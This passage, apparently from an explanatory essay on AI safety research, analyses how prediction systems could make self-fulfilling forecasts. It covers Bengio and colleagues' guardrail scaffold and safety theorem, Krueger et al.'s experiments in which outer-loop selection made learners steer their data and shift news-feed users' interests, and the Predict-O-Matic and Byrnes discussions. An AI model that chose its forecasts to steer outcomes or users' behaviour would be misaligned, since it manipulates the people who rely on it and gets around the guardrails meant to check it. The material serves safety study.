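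This gives each question a single target. For the bank, the predictor should answer 0.246 if the newspaper proposes to print 0.3, and 0.9 if it proposes to print 0.9. For the navigation service, the predictor should answer 0.7 for any announcement below 0.5 and 0.1 for any other. Both answers can be right even though no announcement would be accurate. In effect, the predictor makes a conditional prediction, with the announcement as the action. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could teach it about such effects by creating small artificial cases in which forecasts influence outcomes and adding the results to the data.

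The scaffold must then choose the fixed point. It searches for a number that the predictor would still give after taking that number's publication into account. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the least-harm rule that selects 0.1 in the bank example.

If no such number exists, the scaffold can publish one that comes close. For the navigation service, 0.49 is off by 21 percentage points and 0.50 by 40. A scaffold that works in hundredths and minimises the error would announce 0.49, leaving the probability of a jam at 0.7, although announcing 0.50 would cut it to 0.1. Even a rule based only on accuracy can therefore lead to the worse outcome, so the designers need to decide in advance whether avoiding harm matters more than accuracy.

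The scaffold also includes a guardrail, which withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by too much. Suppose the probability of a run is 0.5 if the newspaper prints nothing. Printing a forecast of 0.9 would raise the odds from 1:1 to 9:1, so a strict enough guardrail would block it.

The scaffold steers by the earlier definition, since it chooses forecasts for their effects. The reasons for its choices are written down, which is an improvement, but they still depend on the predictor's own estimates of harm.

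### What the safety theorem assumes

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a predictor of this kind. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band. At every stage of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is then at most

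C × R.

If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training multiplies this share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is short because the theorem assumes that C exists. The result is reassuring only if C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

They argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that could damage the mental health of 100 users, but only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

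Still, that number is tiny almost entirely because errors are assumed to be independent. A network that fails to recognise one form of manipulation will probably miss it in every conversation, so 10,000 errors could have a single cause. If one predictor in a hundred had that flaw, R would be at least 0.01. The case for a small C is stronger, since a training signal that doesn't depend on consequences gives dangerous predictors no direct advantage. But it could favour them by accident if they shared some other feature that training rewards.

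The argument also covers only harms that need many errors or very large ones, whereas a single misjudged forecast might start a run on a particular bank. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes due to too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, and data that someone has selected to cause harm. They leave open what happens when several predictors interact or when someone builds an agent on top of one. The theorem compares predictors with the ideal posterior, so it helps only if that posterior accounts for the relevant dangers and would be safe over a long series of forecasts.

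Nobody can compute R, but one could show that a proposed value is too low. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, though the claim could still be false if the search found none.

### Incentives from an outer loop

Older experiments show why the ban on selecting saved models by their effects matters. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that could improve their scores by changing the data they would later have to predict. They call this incentive hidden if the learner doesn't act on it.

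In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of 0, and tries to minimise the squared error. The honest prediction is 0 for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. If both normally have a variance of 1, an honest learner has an average loss of 2 per step. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the first number has an average loss of about 1.25, because its loss on that number rises by about 0.25 while its loss on the other falls from 1 to 0.

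Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because each update reduces the current loss, and raising the prediction from 0 to 0.5 only increases that loss. Adding an outer loop called population-based training could make learners fail the test badly, even though the loss function was the same. The loop runs several learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. A learner whose prediction happens to be above 0.5 has an easier number to predict at the next step, so the loop tends to copy it.

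A second test used a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating lowers its reward now but raises it in the next round. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should always defect, yet agents trained with an outer loop or with Q-learning sometimes learned to cooperate.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news feed, designed so that its recommendations could change users' interests and drive some users away. They found that population-based training made users' interests shift earlier, faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, it also changed the mix of users more.

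Their proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so any change it makes benefits another learner. Swapping worked in the two simple tests but not in the news feed, and they don't treat it as a general solution.

An outer loop could also undermine a counterfactual oracle. An erased answer can't influence its own outcome, but answers that people read on Monday might make their behavior easier to predict on Tuesday, when the oracle's answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle is designed to maximize only its reward for the current episode, so it has no incentive to bring this about. But if developers run several oracles in separate cities and keep the one that scores best on erased answers, they may select one whose published answers have made its city easier to predict.

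These experiments are six years old, and the learner in the first test has only two adjustable numbers. They show that selection can produce steering without planning, but not how often this happens when companies train large models. Hudson's later experiments produced steering in small neural networks, though he deliberately let the gradient run through the principal's choice. Bengio and colleagues' rule would forbid both methods. The rule would be harder to enforce on a company that watches how its forecasts turn out and keeps the models that do best, since the company might not think of this as training.

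### The Predict-O-Matic

Demski's Predict-O-Matic story is about whether a machine trained only to predict would make self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer in the story argues that the machine doesn't distinguish between its prediction and the event it predicts. For the machine, the probability of an event given that it predicts the event would then be the probability of the event given that it happens, which is always 1. The machine therefore couldn't tell which of its predictions would bring themselves about.

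Maxwell replied that such a machine would treat itself as one more object in the world, which started a long discussion. He pointed out that a machine trying to predict its own next answer would have to simulate itself making the prediction, and that this simulation would contain another, without end. In practice, it would have to use a rough model of itself.

One commenter showed that a rough model could be enough to cause trouble. Suppose the machine models the box on your desk as making whichever self-fulfilling prophecies lead to the most paperclips. You ask the machine, which is that box, whether your digital records will survive for a century. It calculates that this depends on how well you protect them, which depends on what the box tells you. It predicts that the box would announce the lowest self-fulfilling probability, since people who lose digital records buy more paper and paperclips.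 The machine gives that number, you make little effort to protect the records, and the forecast is accurate. The machine has then behaved as its model of the box predicted, even though it has no goal of making paperclips.

Treating forecasts as interventions blocks the simplest version of this. The scaffold proposes each number from outside, so the predictor doesn't have to predict the box's current answer. But the fate of the records also depends on the system's answers over the next hundred years. The predictor still has to predict those, and a false belief about them might sustain itself in the same way.

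Maxwell and a commenter also disagreed about how the machine learns. Maxwell had in mind a model that learns from a fixed set of past events. The commenter agreed that this wouldn't reward self-fulfilling forecasts, but imagined a machine that makes live predictions and keeps whatever changes improve its score. Maxwell answered that this was reinforcement learning, a different design. The commenter replied that people might train a machine on live predictions while believing they were doing ordinary supervised learning. Krueger and colleagues' first test supports both of them. Gradient descent on a prediction task produced honest forecasts, but adding a selection step around the same task could produce steering.

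Demski also doubted that one could always separate the machine's behaviour from that of its users. For example, someone might often ask the machine what he is going to do, and tend to do whatever it predicts. His behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its predictions make him more regular still. This process leads to a self-fulfilling prediction even though neither the user nor the machine is searching for one.

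### Byrnes's worry about likely answers

In self-supervised learning, a model learns to predict some parts of its data from others, as a language model does when it predicts the next word of a text. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, worried that a capable model trained this way might use its knowledge of the world to predict the effects of its answer, and choose the answer partly on that basis.

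He was unsure where this would lead and said he kept changing his mind. His main guess was that the system would favour answers that lead to unsurprising events. If the system assigns a low probability to an event that an answer would cause, it might be less likely to give that answer.

His second guess was that the system would favour answers with only one likely sequel. Suppose one answer has a 90% probability and could lead to any of 500 equally likely sequels, while another has a 10% probability and only one possible sequel. Each combination of the first answer and a sequel has a probability of 0.0018, while the second answer and its sequel have a probability of 0.1. A system that searches for the single most likely combination therefore gives the second answer, although the first is nine times as likely. A score-maximising forecaster also favours predictable outcomes, but this bias comes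 from how the system searches for an answer and would occur even if training had never rewarded influence.

One reply was that a system doesn't have this bias if it samples from its probabilities instead of searching for the most likely combination. It would give the first answer 90% of the time. Byrnes accepted this, but Kosoy's example shows that a sampling system that keeps learning from the results can still drift towards one outcome.

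Krueger and colleagues' two-number learner has no model of its readers, so it can't show whether a language model would behave as Byrnes feared. A better test would be to ask trained language models questions with several self-fulfilling answers and check whether they favour the more predictable outcomes. Bengio and colleagues suggest a related experiment, which is to fine-tune an existing language model on their objective and check whether it becomes safer and more accurate.

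Byrnes wanted a system that doesn't consider the effects of its answers. He suggested asking it, for example, how people would most likely find a cure for Alzheimer's disease in a world without advanced AI. This is a counterfactual question like Armstrong and O'Rourke's, but without the erasures, so nothing tests the answer automatically. Heitzig's objection matters little here, because a treatment that people would have discovered without AI should work just as well in a world that has it. The objection would matter more if someone asked when the cure will arrive.
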